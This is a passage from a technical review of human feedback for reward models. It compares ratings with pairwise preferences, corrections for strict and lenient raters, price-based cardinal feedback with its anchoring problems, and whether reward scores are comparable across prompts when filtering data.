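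The NVIDIA procedure also favoured agreement. Annotators chose between responses just after rating them, so they could follow their own ratings. Both labels came from the three annotators who agreed most closely, and the researchers dropped pairs on which opinions differed widely or averaged out to no preference.

Choices are also an imperfect standard for checking ratings. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Sage, a test designed mainly for AI judges. Each question has six answers, which make 15 pairs, and the judge sees every pair in both orders. When people took the test, their verdicts on difficult questions were inconsistent between the two orders for 33 per cent of pairs. That is close to the rate at which people changed their choices in the chatbot-memory study described earlier.

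Feng and colleagues also counted how many of a person's 30 verdicts on a question would have to change to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. The average was 6.5. Every pair with inconsistent verdicts needs at least one change, which accounts for about 5 of these and leaves only about 1.5 for contradictions between pairs, such as cycles. Most of the inconsistency therefore comes from trouble judging individual pairs and doesn't suggest that people lack an overall order. Sage compares choices only with other choices, so it doesn't show how often people's ratings contradict their choices. But if people's choices can flip when two answers swap places, some of those choices will inevitably disagree with their ratings, even when both reflect the same standard.

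### Training on ratings or on choices

HelpSteer2-Preference let researchers train reward models on ratings and on preferences for the same prompts and responses. Wang and colleagues started each model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a model must score the better of two responses higher. The model trained on helpfulness ratings got 93.0 per cent. A standard Bradley–Terry model trained on preferences got 91.5 per cent, or 92.7 when training weighted each pair by the strength of the preference. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format of the data matters little, as long as training makes full use of it.

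Combining ratings and choices worked better than using either alone. A Bradley–Terry model that started from the rating-trained model reached 93.7 per cent, and 94.1 per cent after a further adjustment to its weights. This fits the finding about ties, because choices add distinctions that a five-point scale misses.

RewardBench compares only responses to the same prompt, though. The near-equal scores suggest that training on ratings loses little accuracy within prompts, but not that the model's scores are comparable across prompts. Wang and colleagues still recommend rating-trained models for filtering by a fixed threshold, because those models' scores stay roughly between 0 and 4 and each level has a description. The rewards of their best preference-trained model ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench. A described level is easier to interpret than a reward of −33.5, but it is comparable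 across prompts only if raters apply the description the same way on every prompt.

### Strict and lenient raters

Raters bring scales of their own. PRISM is a collection of conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries, who rated the responses from 0 to 100. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, used it to measure how much is lost by treating these people as one average rater. The method takes the score r that a reward model gives each response and fits a separate line for each rater k:

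rating = α_k · r + β_k + noise

The offset β_k is the rater's level, and the slope α_k is the rater's unit, meaning the number of rating points that the rater gives for one point of reward. With only a few ratings per person, a separate line mostly fits noise. PEBS therefore moves each person's estimate towards the average for all raters, and keeps only a fraction ω of the difference:

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

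Here τ² is the true variance between raters, and V is the error variance of this rater's estimate. Suppose τ² is 100 and single ratings have a noise variance of 800. For a rater with 8 ratings, V is 800/8 = 100 and ω is 0.5, so a rater who looks 12 points too harsh is treated as 6 points too harsh. With 32 ratings, V is 25, ω is 0.8 and the correction grows to 9.6 points.

Raj tested how well the lines predicted ratings that had played no part in fitting them, for 1,394 raters:

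| Method | Typical error, in points out of 100 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everybody | 25.52 | |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.0% |
| Separate lines, moved towards the average (PEBS) | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Correcting the offsets alone cut the error by 7.46 per cent, while correcting the slopes alone cut it by 0.74 per cent, so people in PRISM seem to differ much more in level than in unit. Lines fitted to each person's earlier ratings still reduced the error on later ones by 7.55 per cent, so the differences lasted at least as long as the study. Age, education, region and three other traits predicted almost none of these differences. Only gender had a statistically significant effect, and it explained less than 2 per cent of the variation.

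PEBS removes roughly a sixth of the variance left by the single line. This is a useful improvement, but the typical error is still 23 points. The correction also made predictions worse for 28 per cent of raters, because it moves unusual people towards the average. The share of pairs that the model ranked correctly stayed at exactly 68.34 per cent, because a line with a positive slope keeps responses in order.

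### When standardising erases a real difference

For years, people scored translations from 0 to 100 in the evaluations run by the Conference on Machine Translation. To adjust for strict and lenient raters, the organisers standardised each person's scores with the correction described earlier, subtracting the rater's average and dividing by the rater's standard deviation.

This is reasonable if each rater gets a mixed batch from many translation systems. Suppose instead that Ana scores three responses to easy prompts and Ben scores three to hard prompts. Ana scores accurately, and Ben scores 10 points too low.

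| Rater | True quality | Score given | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, easy prompts | 80 | 80 | 1.22 |
| | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| | 60 | 60 | −1.22 |
| Ben, hard prompts | 50 | 40 | 1.22 |
| | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| | 30 | 20 | −1.22 |

Ana's average is 40 points above Ben's. Ben's strictness accounts for 10 of those points, and the other 30 are a real difference in the quality of the responses. Standardising removes all 40, so Ben's best response, with a true quality of 50, now ranks above Ana's response with a true quality of 70. The original scores overstated the gap between the two sets by 10 points but put all six responses in the right order.

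Removing only part of each rater's difference doesn't solve the problem. With ω at 0.8, Ana's scores fall by 16 points and Ben's rise by 16, which leaves a gap of 8 where the true gap is 30. The calculation can't separate a rater's strictness from the weakness of the responses they scored. If Ana and Ben also scored a few of the same responses, and Ben's scores were 10 points lower on those, we could add 10 to all of Ben's scores and keep the true gap.

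The same ambiguity affects the PRISM result. Participants rated responses in conversations they had started themselves, so a low offset could mean that the rater was harsh or that they asked hard questions. The reward model's score can't be relied on to account for weaker responses to hard questions, because Raj trained the model on preferences, which don't determine how its scores on different prompts compare. This doesn't matter for predicting the same person's next rating, since someone who asks hard questions will probably keep asking them, and the 8.58 per cent improvement holds either way. But it matters a great deal if a developer uses the offsets to put everyone's ratings on one scale.

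PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings mentioned earlier, gives cleaner evidence that raters themselves differ. Its annotators all rated the same prompts, so differences in the material can't explain why PEBS reduced the error by 9.66 per cent. But correcting only the offsets or only the slopes made predictions worse on this dataset, so the finding that raters differ mainly in level may not hold beyond PRISM.

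Large annotation projects for language models tend to resemble the case of Ana and Ben more than PluriHarms. Specialists get the difficult prompts, and annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference could skip tasks they felt unable to judge. HelpSteer2 had about 1,000 annotators, and any two of them rarely scored the same responses. With so little overlap, it is hard to tell whether a low average is due to the rater or the prompts, and standardising by rater assumes it is always due to the rater.

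## Can the strength of a preference be measured in a common unit?

A rater's strictness or leniency matters less when a developer uses only the differences between that rater's scores. Ben's scores were all 10 points too low, but the gap between any two of them was correct. A developer who needs a common unit but not a common level could therefore ask annotators how much better one response is than another. Their answers would share a unit only if the same rated difference meant the same difference in quality for a recipe as for medical advice.

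### Two corrections that everyone prefers

The Bradley–Terry model infers how much better one response is than another from how often people choose it. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum give a reason to distrust this inference. In one pair, the responses are identical except that one has an obvious spelling mistake. In another, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Nearly everyone picks the better response in both pairs. If 99 out of 100 annotators do so, the fitted gap is ln 99, or about 4.6, for each pair. The spelling gap is this large because the model measures the difference in value relative to the noise in people's judgments, and people so rarely disagree about spelling that the noise is even smaller than the difference.

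Whitfill and Slocum turn this into a theorem about choosing between language models. They assume that a developer's preferences between models satisfy some standard axioms from economics, which imply that the developer ranks models by their expected reward, added up over prompts. They prove that two reward functions r and r′ rank all models in the same way exactly when r′(x, y) = a·r(x, y) + b(x), where a is positive and the same for every prompt x. This is the condition given earlier for comparable units without comparable levels. A developer with such preferences therefore has a common unit, whether or not the annotators' choices reveal it.

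The theorem is that no method can always find the most preferred model using only comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. The proof uses two models and two prompts. Suppose model A corrects the dangerous advice, model B corrects the spelling, and they are otherwise the same. One developer runs a health service and values these corrections at 100 and 1, respectively. Another is building a proofreading tool and values them at 2 and 3. Both developers prefer the corrected response on each prompt, so they supply identical labels. A method that uses only the labels must choose the same model for both, but the first developer prefers A and the second prefers B. Collecting more labels of this kind doesn't help, because the two developers would agree on those too.

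The theorem doesn't rule out success in particular cases. If one model is at least as good as the others on every prompt, same-prompt choices are enough to identify it. The theorem also assumes that each label records a preference without noise, so it doesn't cover attempts to infer strength from repeated choices. Whitfill and Slocum reject those attempts separately, using the spelling example.

They claim in their subtitle that alignment needs cardinal human feedback, meaning numbers for the strength of a preference, but their proof doesn't show that numbers are necessary. Same-prompt choices fail because they never compare an improvement on one prompt with an improvement on another, and numbers are only one way to make that comparison. Another is to ask the two developers whether they would rather have the medical correction or the spelling correction, which would tell them apart without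 using numbers.

### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum chose money as their unit. Their annotators saw two responses to a prompt and stated the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. For a stated payment w, the reward model minimises the sum over all pairs of:

(r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse) − w)²

A version that trains the language model directly, cardinal direct preference optimisation (CDPO), puts DPO's implicit rewards into the same formula.

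Prices, like choices between responses to the same prompt, leave the prompt offsets undetermined. They also measure how much an improvement is worth rather than how well a response fits its prompt. That makes them suitable for choosing between models, but a developer who wanted well-made answers to trivial questions would need a different measure.

The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, has more than 25,000 judgments by five annotators, on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The annotators reported that naming a price took 6 to 10 per cent longer than only choosing between responses. They agreed about 67 per cent of the time on a small set that several of them judged, but each pair in the training data has only one person's valuation. Some annotators valued improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in dollars.

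As a check, Whitfill and Slocum show a randomly picked high-priced pair and a randomly picked low-priced pair. The low-priced pair has two adequate explanations of the term "nuclear family". In the high-priced pair, somebody asks about common data structures and the rejected response is "#NAME?", which looks like the error a spreadsheet shows when it mistakes text for a formula. The prices are sensible, but almost any measure of strength would separate these two cases.

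To make the five annotators' prices comparable, the researchers divided each person's prices by their standard deviation. This can erase real differences, as standardising did with Ana's and Ben's scores. If one annotator had priced only medical corrections and another only changes of wording, both sets of prices would have the same spread after the division.

### Did the prices improve training?

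On held-out pairs, the squared error between implicit reward gaps and stated prices was 55.92 per cent lower for CDPO than for DPO. But CDPO is trained on prices to minimise this error, while DPO is not trained on prices. Squared error can also be a misleading measure of how well a model captures relative strength. If the true prices of three improvements were 1, 2 and 4, a model that predicted 3, 6 and 12 would have the ratios exactly right but a mean squared error of 28. A model that predicted 2 every time would not distinguish between the improvements at all, yet its error would be 1.7. Whitfill and Slocum matched the overall spread of the prices to the spread that Bradley–Terry implies, which should reduce this problem but not remove it.

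A fairer measure would not depend on the overall scale. Kaufmann and colleagues propose one, the Pearson distance correlation, which is the correlation between the absolute sizes of the true gaps and the predicted ones. In the invented example, it would be 1 for the first model, and the second would have no correlation because its predictions never vary.

The most relevant of the three training experiments in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* used two models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could say which model they preferred overall. In 401 cases, CDPO favoured the preferred model 90.3 per cent of the time and DPO 83.3 per cent. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which CDPO got 44 right and DPO 16. These counts total 60 because both methods counted as right when the annotator was indifferent, which must have happened 12 times. In the other 36 cases, CDPO was right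 32 times and DPO 4.

This is good evidence that prices contain information about trade-offs between prompts that is missing from choices. It is weaker evidence that different people share a unit, because the same annotators seem to have both named the prices and chosen between the models. The estimate may also be too favorable, because the researchers piloted several designs and expanded one that looked promising.

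In the second experiment, a reward model supplied exact reward gaps in place of human prices. CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. The same kind of reward score measured success, so the result shows how useful a common unit would be if annotators could supply one. The third experiment used the human prices to train Mistral-7B:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
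| Favours the preferred response, all pairs equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The shift from style to substance matches what the method should produce, but neither model did much better than guessing on the pairs as a whole. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, which also depend heavily on β. When Whitfill and Slocum lowered it from 0.1 to 0.01, CDPO's figure in the first row rose to 65 per cent and DPO's fell to 50. When they raised it to 0.25, both fell to 34.

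### Are stated prices arbitrary?

People often don't know how much they would pay for something until somebody asks. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy something at that price. Those with above-median numbers offered between 57 and 107 per cent more than the others. For a cordless keyboard, students with the highest fifth of numbers offered $56 on average, while those with the lowest fifth offered $16.

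The order of the prices was far more stable, and more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness, because the prices are consistent with one another although their overall level is arbitrary. Poor information about the products does not fully explain the effect, which also appeared in a second experiment where 132 students listened to an unpleasant noise before naming the payment they would need to hear it again. Those who had first considered an offer of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40.

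These results are a smaller problem for CardinalPrefs than they seem. In each fifth of the students, the keyboard's average price was 1.6 to 2.3 times the trackball's and 1.2 to 1.6 times the rare wine's. The accidental number multiplied all the prices by roughly the same factor, and dividing each person's prices by their standard deviation would remove most of this effect. But each student had only one such number in mind. An annotator who prices thousands of improvements may start with $2 for the first recipe and $20 for the first medical answer, then price later recipes and medical answers to match. Each kind of prompt would then have its own arbitrary unit, and dividing all the annotator's prices by one standard deviation wouldn't correct for that.

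Researchers still dispute how strong anchoring is when people state what they would pay. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes from many kinds of judgment, reports a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or when people had an incentive to be accurate. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) notes that results for preferences have been inconsistent, unlike those for classic anchoring tasks. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* tested these explanations directly on 1,968 people. Incentives made little or no difference, but anchors that were less informative about the right answer had less effect. An annotator's own earlier prices would seem more relevant than a social security number, so they may be stronger anchors.

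The annotators for CardinalPrefs never had to pay, so their answers may also be subject to hypothetical bias, which *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* defines as the difference between what people say they would pay and what they really pay. Whitfill and Slocum reply that the two are usually not very different, citing a 2005 meta-analysis by James Murphy and colleagues, which found that stated values were typically about 1.35 times real ones. Overstatement would undermine the common unit only if people overstated the value of some improvements by a larger proportion than others, perhaps because paying for safer medical advice sounds more responsible than paying for a better joke.

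Prices may also respond too little to quantity. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Critics took this insensitivity to scope as proof that such surveys don't measure economic value. Michael Hanemann replied that the questionnaire had also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, which made them sound alike. In a 1997 review, Richard Carson found that people offered more for larger quantities in most studies that tested for this.

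Annotators have a further advantage over the people in the bird survey, since they price many improvements one after another and can compare them. But they might price larger improvements higher without raising the price by the right amount. A simple check would be to ask them to price the correction of one, three and nine false statements in the same answer. If the prices barely rose, a $5 difference could not be read as five times the improvement of a $1 difference. Whitfill and Slocum report no such check.

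### Close, or hard to see?

Annotators can't price an error that they don't notice, and choices have the same weakness. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models it by writing the log-odds of choosing one response over another as:

log-odds = η + β·Δ

Here Δ is the difference in reward that the annotator would see after taking in everything relevant. The multiplier β measures attention, and differs from pair to pair. The default η covers habits such as favouring the longer response. (This β is unrelated to the one in DPO.) If 62 per cent of annotators choose the first response, the log-odds are 0.5, which fits very different stories:

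| Explanation | Δ | β | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first response is slightly better, and annotators can see it | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| The first response is much better, but the other's error is hard to spot | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The first response is worse, but longer | −1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Xing proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the choice probabilities exactly. Even if every default is zero, any rewards that agree with the majority on each pair will fit those probabilities, given suitable levels of attention. More votes would make the 62 per cent estimate more precise but would not show which row of the table is true.

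Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, A is the best of three responses to a prompt and C is the worst. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer A to C, and 88 per cent prefer B to C because C's fault is obvious, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B therefore ranks first, although A wins both of its comparisons.

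Such patterns produce cycles that no set of scores can fit. Xing looked for them in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 language models. Cycles accounted for 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log-odds, compared with about 2.5 per cent expected by chance (p = 0.008). Limited attention could explain the excess, but so could pooling votes from different people on different prompts. The excess appeared largest for coding, where answers are hard to check, which is consistent with limited attention. The absence of any excess for mathematics fits that explanation less well.

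### Speed and agreement

Response time provides evidence of a preference's strength beyond the choice itself, since people tend to decide faster when the gap between the options is large. In data that Xing reanalysed, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The time taken gave a little information about the size of the difference, while a single choice gave almost none.

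The trouble is that some people are slow, and some prompts are long. ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, therefore compares times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator on texts of similar length. It sorts each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster choices larger gaps. For two comparisons with gaps s₁ and s₂, of which the first was faster, the model maximises:

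[exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1)] · [exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)]

The 1 in each denominator comes from an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which always ranks last and so keeps the other gaps positive. Suppose an annotator chose faster between the two emails than between the two recipes. Gaps of 2 for the emails and 1 for the recipes give a loss of 0.72, and swapping the gaps raises it to 1.53. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is 0.44 either way. The method can therefore learn something about units across prompts, provided that a quick choice means a strong preference on both prompts.

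In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank needed 61 to 83 per cent as much data as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to reach the same accuracy. It did much worse with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that these times were a poor measure of how long the annotators spent choosing, because they also had to answer other questions. Using the annotators' own labels of "slight" and "clear" preference raised the score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by only 0.6 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

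Agreement among the four annotators worked best, with a gain of 3.0 points. For this signal, Kaufmann and colleagues dropped the grouping and compared agreement across the whole dataset. But agreement among four people is a choice rate estimated from four votes. All four would reject both the spelling mistake and the dangerous advice, so the signal can't distinguish Whitfill and Slocum's two cases. It probably works because it gives more weight to clear-cut pairs, which helps a reward model choose between responses to one prompt but doesn't give different prompts a common unit.

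### Slightly better and much better

Many datasets already record whether a response is slightly or much better, and such labels could supply the missing unit. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, turn each label into a margin, a number of reward points by which the preferred response should win. The score that enters their training loss is:

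(reward gap − margin) / q(x)

The scale q(x) represents the prompt's noise. Without a margin, doubling both q(x) and the reward gaps would leave the predicted preferences unchanged, so q(x) could not be determined. Known margins can determine it, but only if there is no way to give each response a single number so that every margin equals the difference between the numbers of the two responses compared.

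Suppose a prompt has three responses, where a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, each with a margin of 1. If the scores for these comparisons are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, adding the first two and subtracting the third gives −0.5. The reward gaps cancel in this sum and leave −1/q(x), so q(x) must be 2. If the margin between a and c were 2 instead, the margins would also cancel and q(x) could be anything.

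This calculation is almost never possible with real datasets. Excluding stray records that compare a response with itself, Khorasani and colleagues found that the condition held for no prompts in HelpSteer2 and for 12 of 22,756 in its successor, HelpSteer3. They therefore trained a small network to predict q(x) from features of the prompt, using the gaps that auxiliary models assigned to prompts outside those models' training data. A prompt tends to get a larger scale when these gaps fall short of the margins. The gaps may fall short because annotators are uncertain or because the auxiliary models are poor at that kind of task, and Khorasani and colleagues don't claim to have recovered the noise.

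The learned scale still seems useful. On 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, a model trained with it beat one trained with a constant scale 57.7 per cent of the time, according to a reward model that scored both responses to each prompt. The strength labels are also informative. When the other annotators of a pair agreed on the better response, one further annotator sided with them 96.4 per cent of the time if they had called the difference slight and 100 per cent of the time if they had called it large.

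Khorasani and colleagues point out that this result can't show whether a strong label reflects a large difference in reward or only a difference that is large compared with the noise. If annotators use "much better" for any difference that is large compared with the noise, the spelling correction can receive that label as easily as the medical one. The calculation of q(x) assumes that strong labels reflect large differences in reward, with margins in the same reward points on every prompt. An annotator who calls one recipe "much better" than another for a difference that would count as "slight" in medical advice is using different units for the two prompts.

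## Do trained reward models score different prompts on one scale?

Developers usually filter data with a trained reward model rather than directly with human ratings. The model's scores always include some offset for each prompt, even when the same-prompt preferences it was trained on don't determine that offset. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether these offsets carry any information about quality.

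### Keeping the best 30 per cent

To imitate a data filter, they pooled 1,512 responses from HelpSteer, four for each of 378 prompts, and ranked them all together by reward. They kept the top 30 per cent (454 responses) and averaged the helpfulness ratings that people had given them. Random selection averages 2.83 on the 0-to-4 scale, and selecting by the human ratings themselves gives 3.73. Six open reward models with seven to eight billion parameters reached between 3.20 and 3.33, about half of the possible improvement over random selection.

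A reward model can get part of this improvement just by ordering the responses to each prompt correctly. To find out how much the offsets contribute, the researchers had two small language models write six reference answers each to every prompt, and subtracted the average reward of those answers:

centred reward = r(x, y) − average reward of the twelve reference answers to x

Any prompt offset appears in both terms and cancels, and the ranking of the responses to each prompt stays the same. But centring removes real differences between prompts too. If the small models fail at a prompt, their low average raises the centred rewards of equally bad responses in the pool. Centring should therefore improve the selection if the offsets are mostly arbitrary, and harm it if they mostly reflect real differences in quality.

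It harmed the selection for all six models:

| Reward model | Trained on | Average rating of selected responses | Change after centring | Share of selection replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Preferences | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 | Preferences | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% |
| Tulu 3 | Preferences | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% |
| URM | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% |
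| DPA | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% |

Each loss is the share of the selection replaced, multiplied by the difference in average rating between the dropped and added responses. For Skywork-Reward-V2, centring the rewards replaced half of the selection. The dropped responses averaged 3.31 and the added ones 2.65, a difference of 0.66, so the loss was 0.33. Selecting by centred reward took more responses from prompts whose answers people had rated badly.

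Subtracting only part of the reference average didn't help either. The researchers chose the best fraction on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. In eleven of twelve cases the best fraction was zero, and in the other it was a tenth. They also fitted a formula that weighted a prompt's reference average separately from a response's distance above or below it, but it did not clearly beat the original rewards. For this pool, the original rewards seem to give a prompt's level about the right weight.

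The losses are most surprising for the three models trained on preferences, since same-prompt preferences can't determine an offset. Tulu 3 is the clearest example because its developers don't report using either HelpSteer dataset. A likely explanation is that models learn general penalties from preferences, such as the one for evasion mentioned earlier, so when a prompt attracts mostly evasive answers, its answers get low rewards overall.

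The rewards could still compare prompts much better. If a filter kept each model's ranking within every prompt but took the ideal number of responses from each prompt, the average rating would rise by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Perfect rankings within prompts would add only another 0.04 to 0.06. However, the ideal numbers depend on ratings from one person per response, so some of the larger gain comes from chance that no reward model could predict.

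### Training on the right averages

Centring changes a model's scores after training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also changed what models learned during training about each prompt's average rating. The regression loss splits into an error in the differences among a prompt's responses and an error in their average. They trained one set of models on both parts, a second set with the average ratings shuffled among the prompts, and a third set without the average.

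They trained small open models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, five times for each version of the loss, and tested them on 1,123 other prompts:

| Model size | Average rating used in training | Same-prompt accuracy | Average rating of selected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | Correct | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| | Shuffled | 74.7% | 3.23 |
| | None | 76.1% | 3.23 |
| 0.6 billion parameters | Correct | 73.4% | 3.30 |
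| | Shuffled | 73.7% | 3.18 |
| | None | 74.2% | 3.20 |

The correct averages improved the selection by 0.10 to 0.12 points, and did so in every matched pair of training runs. At both sizes, the models trained without averages selected worse responses, although they had the highest same-prompt accuracy by less than a percentage point. A developer who chose among these models by same-prompt accuracy would pick the wrong one for filtering.

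Accuracy and selection don't always conflict. In a second experiment, which used 6,667 training pairs from HelpSteer2, the models with correct averages beat both alternatives on both measures. At the larger size, the responses they selected averaged 3.22, compared with 3.04 for a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same pairs.

Averages help on HelpSteer2 even though its human ratings have a between-prompt share of about zero. A share of zero means only that the averages vary no more than they would if responses were paired at random. They still vary, so the model can learn from them that both responses in one pair are good and both in another are bad.

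Absolute ratings therefore seem to have taught these models something about individual responses as well as about the levels of prompts. If the benefit lay only in the offsets, centring would remove it. The models with correct averages led those with no averages by 0.04 before centring and 0.06 after. Their lead over the models with shuffled averages fell from 0.10 to 0.03, which is small enough to be chance.

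### Does a better selection train a better model?

A filter is useful only if the data it keeps improve a language model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered a pool of training data by the original rewards and by the centred rewards, and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on each selection. Of the responses in either selection, only 30 per cent were in both, so the filters did differ. When two larger language models judged the results, neither trained model did better than the other.

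This is weak evidence that the choice of filter doesn't matter. Both trained models won only 50 or 51 per cent of comparisons with the model they had started from, so the training had no visible effect for a better filter to increase. The judges were also unreliable: when the two answers swapped places, one judge chose the same answer as before on only about a quarter of the prompts, and the other on about a tenth.

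In another experiment, filtering the training data by reward lowered a model's win rate. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on preferences from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The model won 39.7 per cent of comparisons on the MT-Bench benchmark without filtering and 34.1 per cent with it. The drop may be due to having less training data after filtering.

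### Do rewards vary too much between prompts?

The between-prompt shares suggest that reward models exaggerate the differences between prompts. On HelpSteer, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found shares of 0.45 to 0.65 for eighteen reward models and AI judges, compared with 0.26 for the human ratings. On HelpSteer2, the six main reward models had shares of 0.34 to 0.64, while the human share was close to zero.

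Noise in the human ratings explains part of the gap on HelpSteer, since the noise-corrected human share of 0.32 to 0.55 overlaps the models' range. Noise can't explain the gap on HelpSteer2, but relative scoring by the raters might.

A high share is also not an error in itself. Stretching the top of the reward scale can change the share without reordering the responses, so a filter still keeps the same ones. A more informative test is whether the differences between prompts match anything people notice.

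Trained reward models don't score responses to short and long prompts on one scale. The researchers split the single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts into a shorter and a longer half. All seventeen models tested gave lower average scores to responses in the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings of the two halves differed by 0.05 standard deviations, which could be chance. For ten of the models, the gap was clearly larger than the human one. A filter that used these scores would discard too many responses to long prompts.

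Repeated training runs show more directly that some of the offset is arbitrary. The researchers trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model five times on the same HelpSteer2 preferences, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. The between-prompt share on HelpSteer ranged from 0.56 to 0.81. When they trained on ratings, it stayed between 0.43 and 0.48, as we would expect if ratings determine the offsets and preferences don't. The average rating of the selected responses also varied more after training on preferences (2.97 to 3.11) than after training on ratings (3.20 to 3.26).

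Responses to one prompt also resemble each other in topic, length and style, which can produce a prompt effect even if the reward model never sees the prompt. When every prompt was replaced with the same short instruction, scores still clustered strongly by the original prompt. But the correlation across prompts between average scores and average human ratings fell from 0.40 to 0.58 with the real prompts to between −0.03 and 0.15 with the fixed instruction. The part of the prompt effect that tracks human ratings evidently depends on how well the responses answer the prompt.

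### Good answers or easy prompts?

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, tried to train a reward model whose scores are comparable across prompts from the start. They used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and inferred from each user's next message how satisfied they were with the previous response. A language model sorted the messages into levels, from 1 for outright rejection to 4 for clear satisfaction. The researchers dropped the ambiguous ones, which left about 186,000 labelled responses.

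Their reward model estimates the chance that a response's label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The reward is the expected label:

R = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3)

To test comparability, they collected 948 other WildChat responses to different prompts, each labelled positive or negative. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen positive response gets a higher reward than a randomly chosen negative one. This measure, ROC-AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. WildReward scored clearly higher than the reward models trained on preferences.

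The comparison favours WildReward because its training labels came from the same collection and nearly the same procedure as the test labels. The labels also partly reflect the language model's judgment, because the instructions for sorting messages allowed it to judge the response when a user's message was unclear.

A model could also pass the test by recognising which prompts tend to get satisfactory responses. Suppose half of the prompts are simple questions, where 80 per cent of responses satisfy the user, and half are difficult coding requests, where 20 per cent do. Suppose also that a model gives 1 to every response to a simple question and 0 to every response to a coding request, whatever the response says. A satisfactory response comes from a simple question 80 per cent of the time and an unsatisfactory one comes from a coding request 80 per cent of the time, so the model correctly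 orders 64 per cent of pairs containing one of each. It ties on another 32 per cent, and each tie counts as half, so its ROC-AUC is 0.80.

The conversation history can also help predict the label, since a user who has already complained twice is likely to complain again. Training a model on the prompt and history alone would show how well they predict the label, but Peng and colleagues report no such baseline.

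In the HelpSteer experiments, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted a predictor that gave all responses to a prompt the same score, so its scores could not distinguish good responses to that prompt from bad ones. It still selected responses with an average rating of 3.02 to 3.15, compared with 2.83 for random selection. For both Skywork models, it did better than the centred rewards, which kept the differences within prompts but removed the differences in level between prompts. WildReward, which was trained for comparability, selected responses with an average rating of 3.24. This was within the range of the six other models, so the training gave it no visible advantage on these ratings.

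It is reasonable for a reward model to score responses to easy prompts higher when it is used to filter data, because those responses are better on average. But if a chatbot shows an answer only when its reward passes a threshold, an excellent answer to a difficult prompt would be penalised for the prompt's difficulty.

Badly written prompts lead to the same problem. Lee and colleagues scored 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts for qualities such as clarity and completeness, and had a language model write several responses to each. Well-written prompts had higher rewards for both their best and worst responses. An ambiguous request probably leads to worse answers, so a lower offset for it could be accurate. But the researchers measured response quality by reward, so the result would look the same if the reward model added a bonus to any response to a clear prompt.

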